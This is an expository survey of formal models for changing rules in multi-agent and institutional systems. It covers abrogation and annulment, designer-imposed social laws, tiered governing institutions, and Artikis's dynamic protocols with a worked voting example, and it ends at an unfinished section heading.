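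A valid change can also make later changes impossible. In the simplest case study, Ada and Bertrand can change rules by voting together as long as neither is a criminal. They adopt a rule that anyone found guilty becomes a criminal. Bertrand is then found guilty, so their vote to repeal the rule doesn't count. Backdating the repeal would not help. Bertrand would never have been a criminal in the rewritten history, but the vote must first count in the current one, where he is. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis that presents the model at greater length, explicitly requires the conditions on a change to hold both before and after it.

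In the last case study, a parliament passes a rule that new fences must be painted white, and somebody builds a fence. The monarch cancels the rule retroactively from its adoption, so the duty to paint the fence disappears. Parliament then removes the monarch's power to cancel rules, also retroactively, which voids the monarch's decree and restores both the rule and the duty. An owner who relied on the decree and left the fence bare complied with the rules available at the time, but is in breach under the newest version. The model records both versions, but a further rule, such as the condition against backdated offences, is needed to determine which one a judge should apply.

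### Ending a rule or erasing it

Lawyers distinguish two usual ways of removing a rule, abrogation and annulment. Abrogation normally ends the rule from then on and leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment also removes its past effects, as if the rule had never existed. If the server's rulebook fines queue-jumpers, an agent that has incurred a fine still owes it if the rule is abrogated, but not if it is annulled.

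In *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), Governatori and Rotolo modelled changes to legal rules in defeasible logic. They gave each rule two dates, one for when it is in force and one for the version of the legal system being consulted. In one of their examples, a tax law in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50 per cent for people who earned more than $100,000 in the previous year, and an amendment on 15 February lowers the rate to 30 per cent. Someone who files a return on 20 January pays 50 per cent, and someone with the same income who files after the amendment pays 30 per cent.

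The second date matters most when a removal is retroactive. Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, in *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications* (2007), consider a law of 2001 that is annulled in 2005. A search for the laws in force in 2001 should omit it from the viewpoint of 2007 but include it from the viewpoint of 2001. Database designers call records that keep both dates bitemporal. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) applies the idea to legal software in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. Such a system needs to distinguish when a norm has legal effect from when officials recorded it, and it cannot infer that a norm is obsolete from how closely the text matches a question. Programs that look up their own rules before acting face the same problem.

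Annulment is harder to model than abrogation because effects form chains. Governatori and Rotolo give an example in abstract letters, which could describe the server. An agent that donates storage counts as a sponsor. A sponsor with a clean record gets priority, and an agent with priority may book the server overnight. Agents that run backups may also book it overnight. One agent has donated storage, has a clean record and runs backups. The group then removes the rule about sponsors.

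If the removal is an abrogation, the agent remains a sponsor and keeps its priority and its overnight bookings. If it is an annulment, the agent loses its sponsor status and its priority, although the rule about priority is unchanged. It may still book overnight because it runs backups, which independently allows this. Deleting the sponsor rule wouldn't be enough, since the agent gained priority while the rule was valid, and that conclusion would carry over into the new version. Governatori and Rotolo therefore add temporary rules that mark and block each conclusion that depends on the annulled rule, unless another rule independently supports it.

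Real abrogations can fall between the two patterns, preserving one effect of the old rule and cancelling another. Suppose a 2006 law classes people with incomes under 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature lowers the limit to 3,000 euros, gives needy people medical aid, and retroactively abrogates the old definition. According to Governatori and Rotolo, jurists may argue that someone with an income of 4,000 euros should keep the house but no longer count as needy, because they would otherwise get medical aid meant for poorer people.

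Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model rule changes without dates, using belief revision, the theory of how to give up a belief while keeping the others as intact as possible. The simplest method gave odd results. For example, a system might contain the rule that people with high incomes pay the top tax rate and the statement that a certain person has a high income. If that statement is withdrawn, the method rebuilds the rules from the remaining conclusions and produces a rule that everybody pays the top rate. Better methods avoided this, but Governatori and Rotolo still concluded that retroactive changes are hard, if not impossible, to simulate without representing time. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, later softened this view and showed that, under some restrictions, revising the set of rules directly can capture significant aspects of annulment and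 abrogation.

In King and colleagues' model, the two kinds of removal differ only in the date from which they take effect. Switching off the fence rule from today leaves existing duties to paint in place, because facts persist until something ends them. Switching it off from the start removes those duties, because the new version recomputes everything that followed from the rule, so the model needs no extra machinery to trace chains of effects. Mixed cases take more work because somebody has to write conditions into the replacement rule, as the British government did in the tax example.

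The models also differ in what a rule of change can depend on. Governatori and Rotolo use meta-rules, rules whose conclusions are themselves rules. King and colleagues object that these can depend only on the situation at a single point in time, so they cannot express a ban on changes that would retroactively make innocent people guilty. Their own model can leave out any rule that allows backdating, but it cannot stop agents from later adopting one, so it cannot express the US Constitution's flat ban on retroactive criminal laws. King suggests giving such a ban a higher priority than ordinary rules of change, for instance because it comes from a higher authority. That would require a defeasible logic like Governatori and Rotolo's, and King left the combination to future work.

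## The view that rules should be changed from above

One view extends King's suggestion about backdated offences to every rule, so that a higher authority makes them all. The company that runs the shared server would set the queue order, and the six agents would follow it.

Changing rules from above has several advantages. The operator can see every request, while each agent sees mostly its own, and the operator can test a new job order on last month's log before applying it. An agent with short jobs gains from "shortest job first", so its support is poor evidence that the rule is good for the group. An operator that earns the same whoever runs first has less reason to favour any agent. If the new order leaves a hospital's job waiting overnight, the hospital knows whom to complain to or sue, which is harder to work out when four programs from four companies voted for the rule. A single source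 of rules also helps the agent that missed the noon message. King argues that formal rules make judgements predictable provided that everybody reasons from the same set, and a single authority that publishes the set can ensure that they do.

### Laws fixed before the agents start

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, worked out a pure form of this view for mobile robots. They had in mind a project to put about a hundred robots in a Stanford building, each programmed by individual members of the department. No single programmer could write all the programs, let alone revise them every time a robot arrived or left. But if everyone programmed as they liked, the robots would keep getting in each other's way, and either a central controller would be overwhelmed by requests to resolve conflicts or the robots would have to negotiate at every step. A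 rule like "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation. They called such rules social laws.

Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in every state where φ is true. The designer also lists the states that agents may need to travel between, called focal states. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that will reach any other focal state, whatever legal actions the other agents take. Forbidding all movement would prevent collisions, but such a law would not be useful because no robot could reach another focal state. Each extra prohibition makes the other agents more predictable but leaves every agent fewer legal actions, so the designer has to balance predictability against freedom of action.

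Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on a grid with n rows and n columns, where two robots collide if they are on the same square. If the robots cannot sense each other, they can avoid collisions by all following one winding loop through every square, but a robot may then need about n² steps to reach the square just behind it. A better law is possible if the robots can sense neighbouring squares and are few relative to the size of the grid. This law sets up one-way streets, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, limits the number of turns, and prescribes a roundabout route within each block. A trip that would take a lone robot t steps then takes at most about t + 2n, and a long trip uses almost no extra energy.

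Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that this law "might seem strange", mainly because it prescribes a route within blocks, but their proofs depend on that route. A robot that senses only one square ahead would be unlikely to propose that route. So the example supports the claim that designers can find rules that participants would miss, at least in a world simple enough to prove theorems about.

Shoham and Tennenholtz show that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They also identify conditions that make the problem manageable, such as a limit on the number of focal states combined with short, predictable plans. A slow search may be acceptable anyway, since agents plan all the time but the designer needs to find the law only once.

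The designer needs to find a useful law only once if the system stays the same. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that designing laws in advance is sometimes infeasible, because the designer doesn't know what the agents will be like or because they change over time. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) offered a partial remedy, which is to choose a useful law that constrains the agents as little as possible. Suppose six agents could all finish their work under a law giving each a fixed time slot, and also under one that only forbids interrupting a job during its first ten minutes. If an agent's jobs grow longer, it can adapt under the second law without a rule change.

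A bigger problem is that the theory assumes agents follow the law. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that following some laws might be irrational when each agent has a different designer. This is the case in open systems. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, add that social laws deal only with what agents are permitted to do. These laws leave out institutional power, so a social law cannot specify whose act counts as changing it, and the designer's power to change it exists only outside the system.

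### Changes that the designer plans

*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) criticizes the usual practice of specifying open systems at design time, with no support for modifying the specification while the system runs. This is an objection to fixed laws but not to authority from above, because the designer can also plan the changes.

Nick Tinnemeier, Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer took this approach in *Programming Norm Change* (2010), which gives programmers a language for writing rules that modify norms while the system runs. The server's programmer might write a rule that replaces order of arrival with "shortest job first" whenever the average wait exceeds an hour. The agents could trigger the change by sending more jobs, but they would have no say in which rule came next. The programmer could test both queue orders and the switch between them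 beforehand. But the system cannot deal with anything the programmer failed to foresee, such as agents that start understating the length of their jobs as soon as the new order applies.

In *Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions through norms and institutional agents*, Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2006) let the institution itself search for rules that better meet its designers' goals, but "agents are not allowed to change norms". Their example is a road junction simulated on a grid, with ten cars. Cars must give way to the right, and a car turning left must give way to oncoming traffic. Police agents catch some of the offenders, who lose points from their licences, and a car with no points left has to leave. The police agents only detect violations, while the traffic authority decides how large the fines are and how many police to deploy. The authority can observe the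 whole grid, but each car sees only the squares around it.

The authority used a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores many candidate settings, keeps the best ones and recombines them. The score gave much more weight to keeping collisions and offences low than to keeping expulsions and police numbers low. The five groups of simulated drivers responded to fines above different thresholds, ranging from 5 to 14 points. In 14 of the 15 searches, both fines ended up above the drivers' threshold. Bou and colleagues count the other search as a failure because one fine was too low. Yet it scored slightly higher than the other two searches for the same drivers, so either that fine mattered little or the scores were noisy.

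Unlike the robots on the grid, these cars can break the rules, and they often do. The searches mostly settled on 93 per cent of the maximum police presence, because the designers had given the cost of policing only a tenth of the total weight. Even with that many police, and with fines above the threshold, the formula for the drivers' behaviour has them complying only about 65 per cent of the time. Changing the rules from above is only as good as the goals that the authority pursues. A driver might well object to the weights used here, but no car could contest them.

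### Institutions that govern institutions

An authority can also control rules without writing them. King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, arrange institutions in tiers. The first tier governs the agents. The second governs the first by requiring it to impose certain norms on the agents or forbidding it to impose others. A third tier can govern the second in the same way, and so on. One of their examples is the European Union, whose directives constrain the laws member states make.

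The framework uses two kinds of norm, each with an aim a and a deadline d:

- obl(a, d) is an obligation that a happen, or become true, before d. It is fulfilled if a comes strictly before d, and violated if d comes first.
- pro(a, d) is a prohibition on a happening, or being true, before d. It is violated if a comes before d or at the same moment, and it lapses harmlessly if d comes first.

Suppose somebody has to share their location before leaving the area. With the names of people and places left out, that obligation is

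obl(share_location, leave)

Norms start and stop applying, just as other facts start and stop being true. A norm can therefore serve as the aim or the deadline of another norm:

pro(obl(share_location, leave), leave)

Here the inner norm is about a person's behaviour, and the outer norm forbids the institution behind it from imposing any such obligation until the person leaves. A norm about behaviour is first-order, and a norm about first-order norms is second-order. Each tier can create and end only norms of its own order, so the second tier can forbid the first from imposing an obligation but cannot delete one that the first has imposed.

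King and colleagues illustrate this with crowdsensing, which means collecting data from many people's phones. A requester wants photographs of weather damage and offers a contract to a provider, someone with a phone in the area. Under the contract, which is the first tier, a provider who receives a request for a photo must send it before leaving the place, and a provider who receives a request for their location must share it before leaving. The provider has a service policy, which is the second tier, and rejects any contract that does not comply with it. The policy contains the prohibition above, which applies whenever the provider enters a sensitive place. It also requires that the provider accept a request for a photo before any duty to send one arises:

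obl(accept, obl(send_photo, leave))

The test is a sequence of three events, beginning on street A. Street B is a sensitive place.

| Event | Under the contract | Under the service policy |
|---|---|---|
| The requester asks for a photo | New duty to send a photo before leaving street A | New requirement that acceptance come before any such duty |
| The provider walks to street B | Violation by the provider, who left without sending a photo | Violation by the contract, because the duty arose before acceptance; new ban on any duty to share the location |
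| The requester asks for the provider's location | New duty to share it before leaving street B | Ban still in force |
| (next step) | Duty still in force | Violation by the contract, because it imposed a banned duty |

A program detects the violations by running both tiers on the same events. After each event it works out which norms the contract now imposes and which ones somebody has fulfilled or broken, and passes these up to the policy. If the policy bans any of them, the program records a second-order violation at the next step. It can do this for one sequence of events or for every possible sequence up to a chosen length, so the provider can check the contract before accepting it. This gives some support to the claim that an authority can test rules before they bind anybody.

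The second row shows that a norm that breaks a higher one still applies. The provider never accepted the request for a photo, yet it has broken a duty to send one. In the terms of the purchase-order example, the contract had the power to create the duty but not permission to do so. By contrast, in the hierarchies of norm-issuing officers that Boella and van der Torre studied, a permission from a higher authority overrides a contrary obligation from a lower one.

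The violations then go to a revision step that uses inductive logic programming, a technique for finding rules that fit a set of examples. Here the violations are examples of what the contract must not produce, and the program searches for the smallest edits that prevent them, measured for instance by the number of conditions added or removed. It found several edits, including one that makes the duty to send a photo begin when the provider accepts the request, instead of when the requester makes it. Another creates the duty to share a location only if the place is not sensitive. With both edits, the same three events no longer violate the policy.

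Deleting both duties would also satisfy the policy, but then the requester would have no reason to offer the contract. Looking for small edits makes this less likely, and King's later thesis describes the aim as staying as close as possible to the designers' original intentions. The number of edits is a crude measure of that closeness, since removing a single "not" can reverse a rule.

The framework evaluates the norms that a rule produces, not the rule itself. For example, a contract clause about sensitive places violates the policy only when somebody triggers it. King and colleagues note that EU directives work differently, because a country can breach a directive simply because its legislation as a whole falls short. An authority can still use the framework to assess a proposed rule change by adding the new rule and checking whether any sequence of events then leads to a violation.

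In this example, the provider wrote the higher-tier policy and is also a party to the contract, so the higher tier is not neutral. King and colleagues suggest that the provider's employer could supply a third tier, such as a rule that the policy must demand payment, but the employer has interests too. Tiers make rules subject to other rules, but whether the result is impartial depends on who writes the higher ones.

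### Local knowledge and the top tier

People at the top may see the whole system and still miss what the participants know. The server's operator can see how long each job takes, but perhaps not that one agent's long job could easily wait until morning. If so, the agents might make better rules for themselves. Whether they would is partly an empirical question, which experiments comparing imposed and self-made rules have begun to address.

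King and colleagues reply with the principle of subsidiarity, which leaves to the local level whatever it can do itself. Because a higher tier only obliges or prohibits, the designers of the lower tier can choose how to respond to a prohibited norm. They can drop it, replace it with a permitted norm that serves the same purpose, or keep it if they think its benefits outweigh the consequences of breaking the higher rule. On the server, the operator might require only that no job wait more than two hours. The six agents could then use order of arrival, shortest job first or a system of swapping places, and the operator would not need to know which jobs are urgent.

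This is a good reply when the higher rules are general and the facts they depend on are easy to establish, as waiting times are. It is harder to establish whether a place is sensitive. King and colleagues assume that a trusted third party can confirm that the provider is in a sensitive place without revealing where, but somebody still has to decide which places are sensitive. If the higher authority decides, it needs the local knowledge that subsidiarity was supposed to make unnecessary. If the provider decides, it could call any street sensitive whenever it is asked for its location.

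The option of keeping a prohibited norm also means that the higher rule can only discourage the norm by attaching a consequence to it. For a contract, the consequence is that the provider rejects it. Elsewhere it would have to be a punishment, which King and colleagues leave to future work. If breaking the higher rule has no consequence, those who are free to choose how to comply are also free not to comply.

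Subsidiarity is also partly compatible with the rival views. If the operator sets only the two-hour limit, the agents must still choose among the queue rules that meet it, perhaps by vote or by argument. Control from above then restricts what the agents may decide, and the dispute is about how tight the restrictions should be.

The other main objection is that somebody must govern the top tier. The framework checks each of its three tiers against the one above it, so nothing checks the third, which is the top one. Adding a fourth tier would only move the gap up. For software, the top tier is usually a company, and defenders of the view can count this as an advantage because courts and regulators have authority over companies. One example King and colleagues give is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which governs financial firms and the obligations they impose on their clients.

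The case for changing rules from above depends on how closely outsiders watch whoever changes them. If six agents share a server and its operator starts selling places at the front of the queue, the operator profits from a rule that the agents have no way to change. Defenders can fairly respond that voting also depends on a rule somebody has to set, such as that four votes are enough. But unlike the operator, agents that vote for a bad queue rule have to wait under it themselves.

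## The view that participants should change the rules: dynamic protocols

Agents that have to wait under a bad queue rule have a reason to replace it, and they may notice the problem first. Suppose twenty more agents join the server, and one of the original six still takes nine turns in a row, which was harmless when the queue was short. Within seconds, the agents could lower the limit to three turns, while the operator might not look at the log until Monday.

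Alexander Artikis, a computer scientist at the Greek research centre Demokritos, developed an infrastructure for members to change the rules while a system runs. He presented it at two conferences in 2009 and extended it in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*. Any ordinary member may try to change the rules, whereas only the traffic authority could adjust the fines at Bou and colleagues' road junction. A designer could also give a few chosen agents the power to change the rules directly.

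Artikis did not assume that agents would use this power for the common good. An agent might propose lowering the limit on turns because the system has become crowded, or because that agent is next in line. Much of his infrastructure therefore restricts what agents may propose.

### Levels and degrees of freedom

In Artikis's example, a chair assigns a shared processor to one member at a time. This activity is the object protocol. If members disagree about one of its rules, they can start a meta protocol, a procedure for deciding whether to change it. The object protocol is level 0. Level 1 decides on changes to the rules of level 0, level 2 decides on changes to the rules of level 1, and so on up to level k − 1 in a system with k levels. (Artikis adapted this from Gerhard Brewka's dynamic argument systems, in which the parties to a debate can start debating its rules.)

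The example has three levels, and the members vote at levels 1 and 2. They can go straight from level 0 to level 2. A member that dislikes the majority needed to change the queue can therefore call a vote on that majority without first calling one on the queue.

At each level some rules are fixed, and the rest are degrees of freedom, which members may change while the system runs. Level 0 has three:

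- Who gets the processor next: whoever asked first, a random choice, agents asking to run a certain type of job, or agents with no sanctions.
- How many times in a row the chair may give the processor to the same agent: three, six or nine.
- What that agent may run: any type of job, or only the type it named in its request.

Choosing a value for each of these gives a complete rule set, which Artikis calls a specification point. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of them. Level 1 has one degree of freedom, the majority that a motion needs. Level 2 has none because the designer has fixed its voting rule, so there are no levels above it.

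The members can choose only among options the designer listed, as in King and colleagues' model. How much power they have therefore depends on which rules the designer turned into degrees of freedom, and Artikis leaves that choice to each application.

### From a proposal to a new rule

Artikis first wrote the infrastructure in the Event Calculus, a logical language for describing events and their effects. Four predicates are enough to follow it:

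- "E happensat T" means that event E occurs at time T.
- "E initiates F at T" means that if E occurs at T, fact F begins to hold.
- "E terminates F at T" means that if E occurs at T, fact F stops holding.
- "F holdsat T" means that fact F holds at time T.

A fact holds if it was true at the start or an earlier event made it true, and no event has made it false since. Artikis and Pitt show in their tutorial that a program can apply this definition to a log of events to work out which powers, permissions and duties each agent has at any moment.

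The transition protocol is the procedure for moving from one level to a higher one. It begins when a member proposes a new rule set. If another member seconds the proposal and nobody objects, the change takes effect without a vote. If nobody seconds it, nothing happens. If one member seconds it and another objects, the proposer and the objector argue about it, and then the group votes.

Only some proposals count. With a few names changed for readability, the rule for the power to propose is:

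```
pow(Ag, propose(New, L)) holdsat T  ←
    role(Ag, 0) = member     holdsat T  ∧
    rules(L) = Old           holdsat T  ∧  Old ≠ New  ∧
    protocol(L + 1) = idle   holdsat T  ∧
    properties(New, L)       holdsat T
```

In words, agent Ag has the power at time T to propose that level L adopt the rule set New if four conditions hold. Ag must be an ordinary member, so the chair can't propose changes. New must differ from the rules in force. No vote on the rules of level L may be under way. New must also have whatever properties the designer requires. In the example, this last condition excludes 3 of the 24 rule sets, which favour agents asking to run a certain type of job but then let them run anything. An agent could name the favoured type just to gain an advantage. A proposal from an agent without the power has no effect, like the noon message about the queue.

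If there is a vote, the chair of the processor also chairs the vote, and every member without a sanction may take part. The rules change when the chair declares the motion carried:

```
declare(C, New, carried, L + 1) initiates rules(L) = New at T  ←
    pow(C, declare(New, carried, L + 1)) holdsat T
```

The declaration is therefore the ratification step that turns a proposal into a binding rule, so the chair has more influence than its lack of a vote suggests. Artikis and Pitt run a voting example in which a motion wins by two votes to one. The chair has the power to declare the result but permission only to declare the motion carried. It declares the motion lost anyway and is sanctioned. A chair willing to accept the penalty could use this power to defeat a rule change that the members had passed.

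After the rules change, members still need to find out. Some may be unreachable, and others may be halfway through a transaction that began under the old rules. Artikis and Pitt describe how an existing framework, Law-Governed Interaction, handles the period when agents follow different versions. A controller attached to each agent blocks messages from agents that already follow a newer version, and each new version includes instructions for dealing with messages sent under the previous one. Agents update each other as they communicate, so an agent that missed an announcement would learn of the change the next time it contacted an agent that had received it. This depends on controllers that the agents cannot bypass, and Artikis and Pitt list the problem as open for systems without such controllers.

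### Measuring the size of a change

An agent may have the power to make a proposal without having permission to make it. Artikis uses permission to discourage drastic changes. He treats the possible rule sets as points in a space, defines a distance between them, and permits agents to propose only rule sets within a certain distance of a reference point. In the 2009 version, the reference point was a desired rule set, the one that would serve the system best under current conditions.

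To calculate a distance, the designer first assigns a number to each option. Suppose the designer numbers the four ways of choosing the next agent 0 for order of arrival, 1 for random choice, 2 for priority by job type and 3 for priority to agents without sanctions. The limits of three, six and nine turns become 0, 1 and 2. Letting agents run any job is 0, and restricting them to the type they named is 1.

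Suppose the desired rule set is order of arrival, nine turns and any job, or (0, 2, 0). A member proposes priority by job type, nine turns and only the named type, or (2, 2, 1). With the ordinary Euclidean distance, the result is

√((2 − 0)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

If the threshold is 2, the member has no permission to make this proposal.

Artikis's 2010 version measures distance from the rules currently in force, so members can reach in two permitted steps a rule set that is too far away for one. Suppose the group starts at (0, 2, 0), with the same threshold. A member may first propose random choice with only the named type, (1, 2, 1), which is about 1.41 away. Once the group adopts it, priority by job type is only 1 away, and a member may propose that next. If distance were measured from the desired point instead, priority by job type would still be 2.24 away, and members would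 not be permitted to propose it.

Measuring from the current rules therefore slows change without limiting how far it can eventually go, which suits Artikis's stated aim of favouring gradual change. Measuring from a desired point does limit how far the rules can drift, but someone has to choose that point. It can also keep a group that has already drifted from improving its rules. From (3, 0, 1), which is about 3.74 from the desired point, a move to (2, 2, 1) would be a clear improvement, but the agents would have no permission to propose it.

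Either way, the distances depend on how the designer numbered the options. If random choice and priority by job type swapped numbers, the first proposal above would be only 1.41 from the desired point, and the member could make it. The designer therefore helps decide which rule changes agents may propose. Artikis allows weights for the more important degrees of freedom, or a metric that uses no numbering, but the designer has to choose these too.

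### Seven agents and one processor

Artikis illustrated the infrastructure with a run involving a chair and six members. At the start, the processor goes to whoever asked first, and changing a rule at level 1 or level 2 takes a 75 per cent majority. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 ask for the processor, in that order. Agents 3 and 5 are last in the queue and would prefer a random choice, so they first try to lower the majority needed to change the rules.

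| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | Agent 3 proposes that level 1 should need only a simple majority |
| 16–17 | Agent 1 objects, and agent 5 seconds |
| 28–31 | After an argument, the members vote 5 to 1 in favour at level 2, and the chair declares the motion carried |
| 35 | Agent 5 proposes random choice, without having permission |
| 36–39 | Agent 3 seconds, and agent 2 objects |
| 51–54 | After an argument, agents 3, 4 and 6 vote in favour at level 1 and agents 1 and 2 against, and the chair declares the motion carried |
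| 58 | The chair gives the processor to agent 3 |

The first motion received 83 per cent of the votes, enough to pass under the 75 per cent rule at level 2. The second received 60 per cent, which would have failed under the old rule. Agent 5 could not vote on its own proposal because it had been sanctioned for making it. With its vote, the motion would have had four votes out of six, or 67 per cent, which is still too few under the old rule.

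Like the head of department who ordered a microscope against the dean's instructions, agent 5 had the power to act but not permission. Its proposal of random choice was therefore valid, but the agent was penalized for making it. The chair's declaration takes effect whether or not the original proposal was allowed. A sanction can deter an agent from proposing a change, but it doesn't undo a change that the agent had the power to start. Here the deterrent was weak, because agent 5 lost a vote that its side turned out not to need.

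The votes mostly match the agents' interests. If all the jobs were equally long and no more arrived, a random order would give each of the four waiting agents an average position of 2.5. That is worse for agents 1 and 2, who are currently first and second, and better for agents 3 and 5, who are third and fourth. Agents 4 and 6 had not asked for the processor, so two agents with nothing at stake in the current queue cast the deciding votes.

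Agent 2's behaviour is harder to explain. It objected to random choice and voted against it, but it had earlier voted for the simple majority rule that let random choice pass. Without its vote, the motion to adopt simple majority would have had four votes out of six and failed. The 75 per cent rule had let any two of the six members block a change to the queue, so Agent 2 helped to abolish a protection that it needed almost immediately afterwards.

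### Closing the two-step route

One remedy is to make the distance test a condition of the power to propose. Agent 5's proposal would then have been void, and there would have been no vote on it. Artikis already withholds the power for the three inconsistent rule sets. But he warns that, for some thresholds, agents may never have permission to leave most of the rule sets. A determined majority can still leave without permission and accept a sanction, but it couldn't leave if the test governed the power to propose.

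Withholding power also fails if the members can change the permitted distance. Artikis suggests that designated agents might raise it when conditions change, or that members might change it in much the same way as they change other rules. In the second case, members can again proceed in two steps, first voting for a larger distance and then making the change that used to be too far.

Another remedy is to fix the majority at level 1 by removing it from the list of degrees of freedom. Random choice would then have failed by three votes to two. But any two members could also block every future change, even one that the other four urgently needed. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, in *How to Amend a Constitution?*, treat this as a general problem of entrenchment, or making a rule harder to change. Rules that are too easy to amend may change so often that they cause chaos, but rules that are too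 hard to amend can also destabilise a group.

A designer could instead let agents change the required majority but make that change harder. In an example from a 2021 poster by Abramowitz and colleagues, decisions need two-thirds of the votes, but a simple majority can amend that requirement. Three-fifths of the voters then lower it to three-fifths and pass the decision they want. A two-thirds requirement for amendments would have stopped them. Artikis's example already has a safeguard of this type, since lowering the majority took 75 per cent at level 2. It failed because agents 3 and 5 needed 75 per cent of the members to support simple majorities, not random choice, and agent 2 supported simple majorities.

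In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) studies voting rules that voters can use to decide whether to replace the rule itself. His basic model assumes voters who do not consider what a new rule may lead to, which fits agent 2 well. He also considers voters who look further ahead and may keep a rule because they expect its replacement to lead to something worse. Whether a group needs a fixed majority therefore depends partly on how well its members can foresee the next vote.

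Gafni also doubts that a stricter rule for changing the voting rule offers much protection unless the designers build it carefully. Ordinary decisions can cover budgets, appointments and emergencies, and whoever controls these may be able to make the stricter rule ineffective. Artikis's example has a similar weakness, because sanctions at any level remove an agent's vote at every higher one. A simple majority at level 1 could forbid agents to run any type of job except the one they named. Agents that broke the new rule would receive sanctions and lose their votes at level 2, so the majority could reach 75 per cent there without persuading anyone.

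Artikis mentions limits on how often the rules of a level may change and on how many changes one agent may propose. Neither would have made much difference here, because each level changed only once and agents 3 and 5 made one proposal each. An effective limit would have to apply across all levels, for example by requiring a delay between a new voting rule and the first vote held under it. That would have given agent 2 time to propose restoring the 75 per cent rule, although the proposal would have needed a 75 per cent majority at level 2.

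Punishing the seconder would have defeated the proposal in this case. Artikis notes that a designer can restrict permission to second proposals in the same way as permission to make them. If agent 3 had received a sanction for seconding agent 5's forbidden proposal, it would have lost its vote too. Agents 4 and 6 would then have tied with agents 1 and 2, and a tie is not a simple majority. With a few more supporters, however, the group could have won despite both sanctions.

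### Taking the system's performance into account

In the 2010 version, Artikis added a second test for permission, based on how well a rule set is expected to serve the whole system. An agent may propose a rule set if it has the power to do so, the rule set is close enough to the current one, and the rule set's expected utility reaches a minimum or exceeds that of the current rules. The comparison with the current rules lets a group in a bad situation move to a slightly better one, which the test based on a desired point may not allow.

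If the expected utility of the current rules falls below the minimum, each member also has a duty to propose any better rule set that it has permission to propose. The duty ends if another member's proposal passes and solves the problem. Such a duty could help with a common difficulty in self-government, where everybody can see that a rule is bad but nobody tries to change it.

Artikis reran the example with these tests, and the votes came out the same. This time, agent 5 lacked permission because the expected utility of random choice was below both the minimum and the expected utility of order of arrival. The new rules also give the members a duty after the vote to propose something better, because random choice falls below the minimum. Oddly, if order of arrival is still close enough, agents 3, 4 and 6 must propose going back to the rule they have just voted to abolish or risk a sanction,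 though they have no duty to vote for it.

The utility test is reliable only if it measures utility well. Artikis suggests that the designer could use agents' average waiting time. But neither order of arrival nor random choice takes account of how long jobs are, so over time the average wait should be the same under both. On that measure, there would have been no reason to forbid agent 5's proposal. Artikis assigned utilities in the example using simple rules and chose the thresholds arbitrarily, so the run doesn't show that the members made a mistake. One argument for letting members override the test is that, if the measure is wrong, a majority can accept the penalty and adopt the better rule anyway.

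This version is written in C+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the possible transitions between them. A program called the Causal Calculator translates the description into formulas of ordinary logic and searches for states with a given feature. Artikis used it to show that, in the example, no agent is ever both obliged and forbidden to make the same proposal. He also showed that when a chair uses its power to declare a motion carried, the rules one level down always change. Designers can run such checks in advance because they know all the possible rule sets. The program becomes slow for large systems. The Event Calculus version processes a log of events efficiently, but Artikis's implementation cannot prove general properties.

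### Recent systems

Few current tools could represent what happened to agent 5. Marino and colleagues observe that the actively developed frameworks for governing groups of agents still focus on duties and neglect institutional power. Jeremy Pitt has continued the earlier line of work. *Constitutional Choice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) discusses simulated communities based on a thought experiment in which the founders agree on rules for participation, legislation and entrenchment before making their other rules.

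Some recent systems built on language models, programs that generate text and code, give agents more freedom than Artikis did. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the agents write laws directly as code instead of choosing from a designer's list of options. Other systems shorten the procedure. In one condition of *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents propose amendments every ten turns and vote on them immediately by simple majority, with the debate stage off. In Artikis's run, objecting and arguing gave the members time to notice what a proposal would do, though this did not help agent 2.

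*AgentCity* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Artikis on the voting rule. Its agents can legislate about the contracts that govern their tasks but cannot amend the contracts that set out the legislative procedure. This prevents them from doing what agents 3 and 5 did, and the paper therefore limits its claim of self-governance to rules about tasks. Cardano, a blockchain whose users vote on how to run it, has no such restriction. According to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), users can vote to change the conditions for approving proposals, which creates a risk of capture through a series of rule changes. The paper lists as an open question whether rules about changing rules should be harder to change than other rules.

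A small experiment comes closer to Artikis's combination of adjustable and fixed rules. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), six language-model modules judged six designs for keeping a network of computers in agreement when some of them fail or cheat. Three modules ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. AI designed the rule for combining their judgements, and the modules' system could revise it once, subject to outside validation. Certain requirements stayed fixed throughout, including that every design tolerate faults in just under a third of the computers and come with an explanation of at most 500 words.

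The revised rule accepted three designs, one more than the original. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz report that the fixed requirements still held, but they do not claim that the method would withstand strategic manipulation, which was the problem in Artikis's run. The increase is also hard to interpret as an improvement, because they assumed from the start that all six designs met the requirements and measured only how many designs a rule accepted. A rule that accepted everything would have scored highest. They found that rules which accepted more designs gave individual modules less ability to block one. The six members also gave up some of this ability when they replaced 75 per cent with a simple majority.

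## Voting on rule changes and the right to take part

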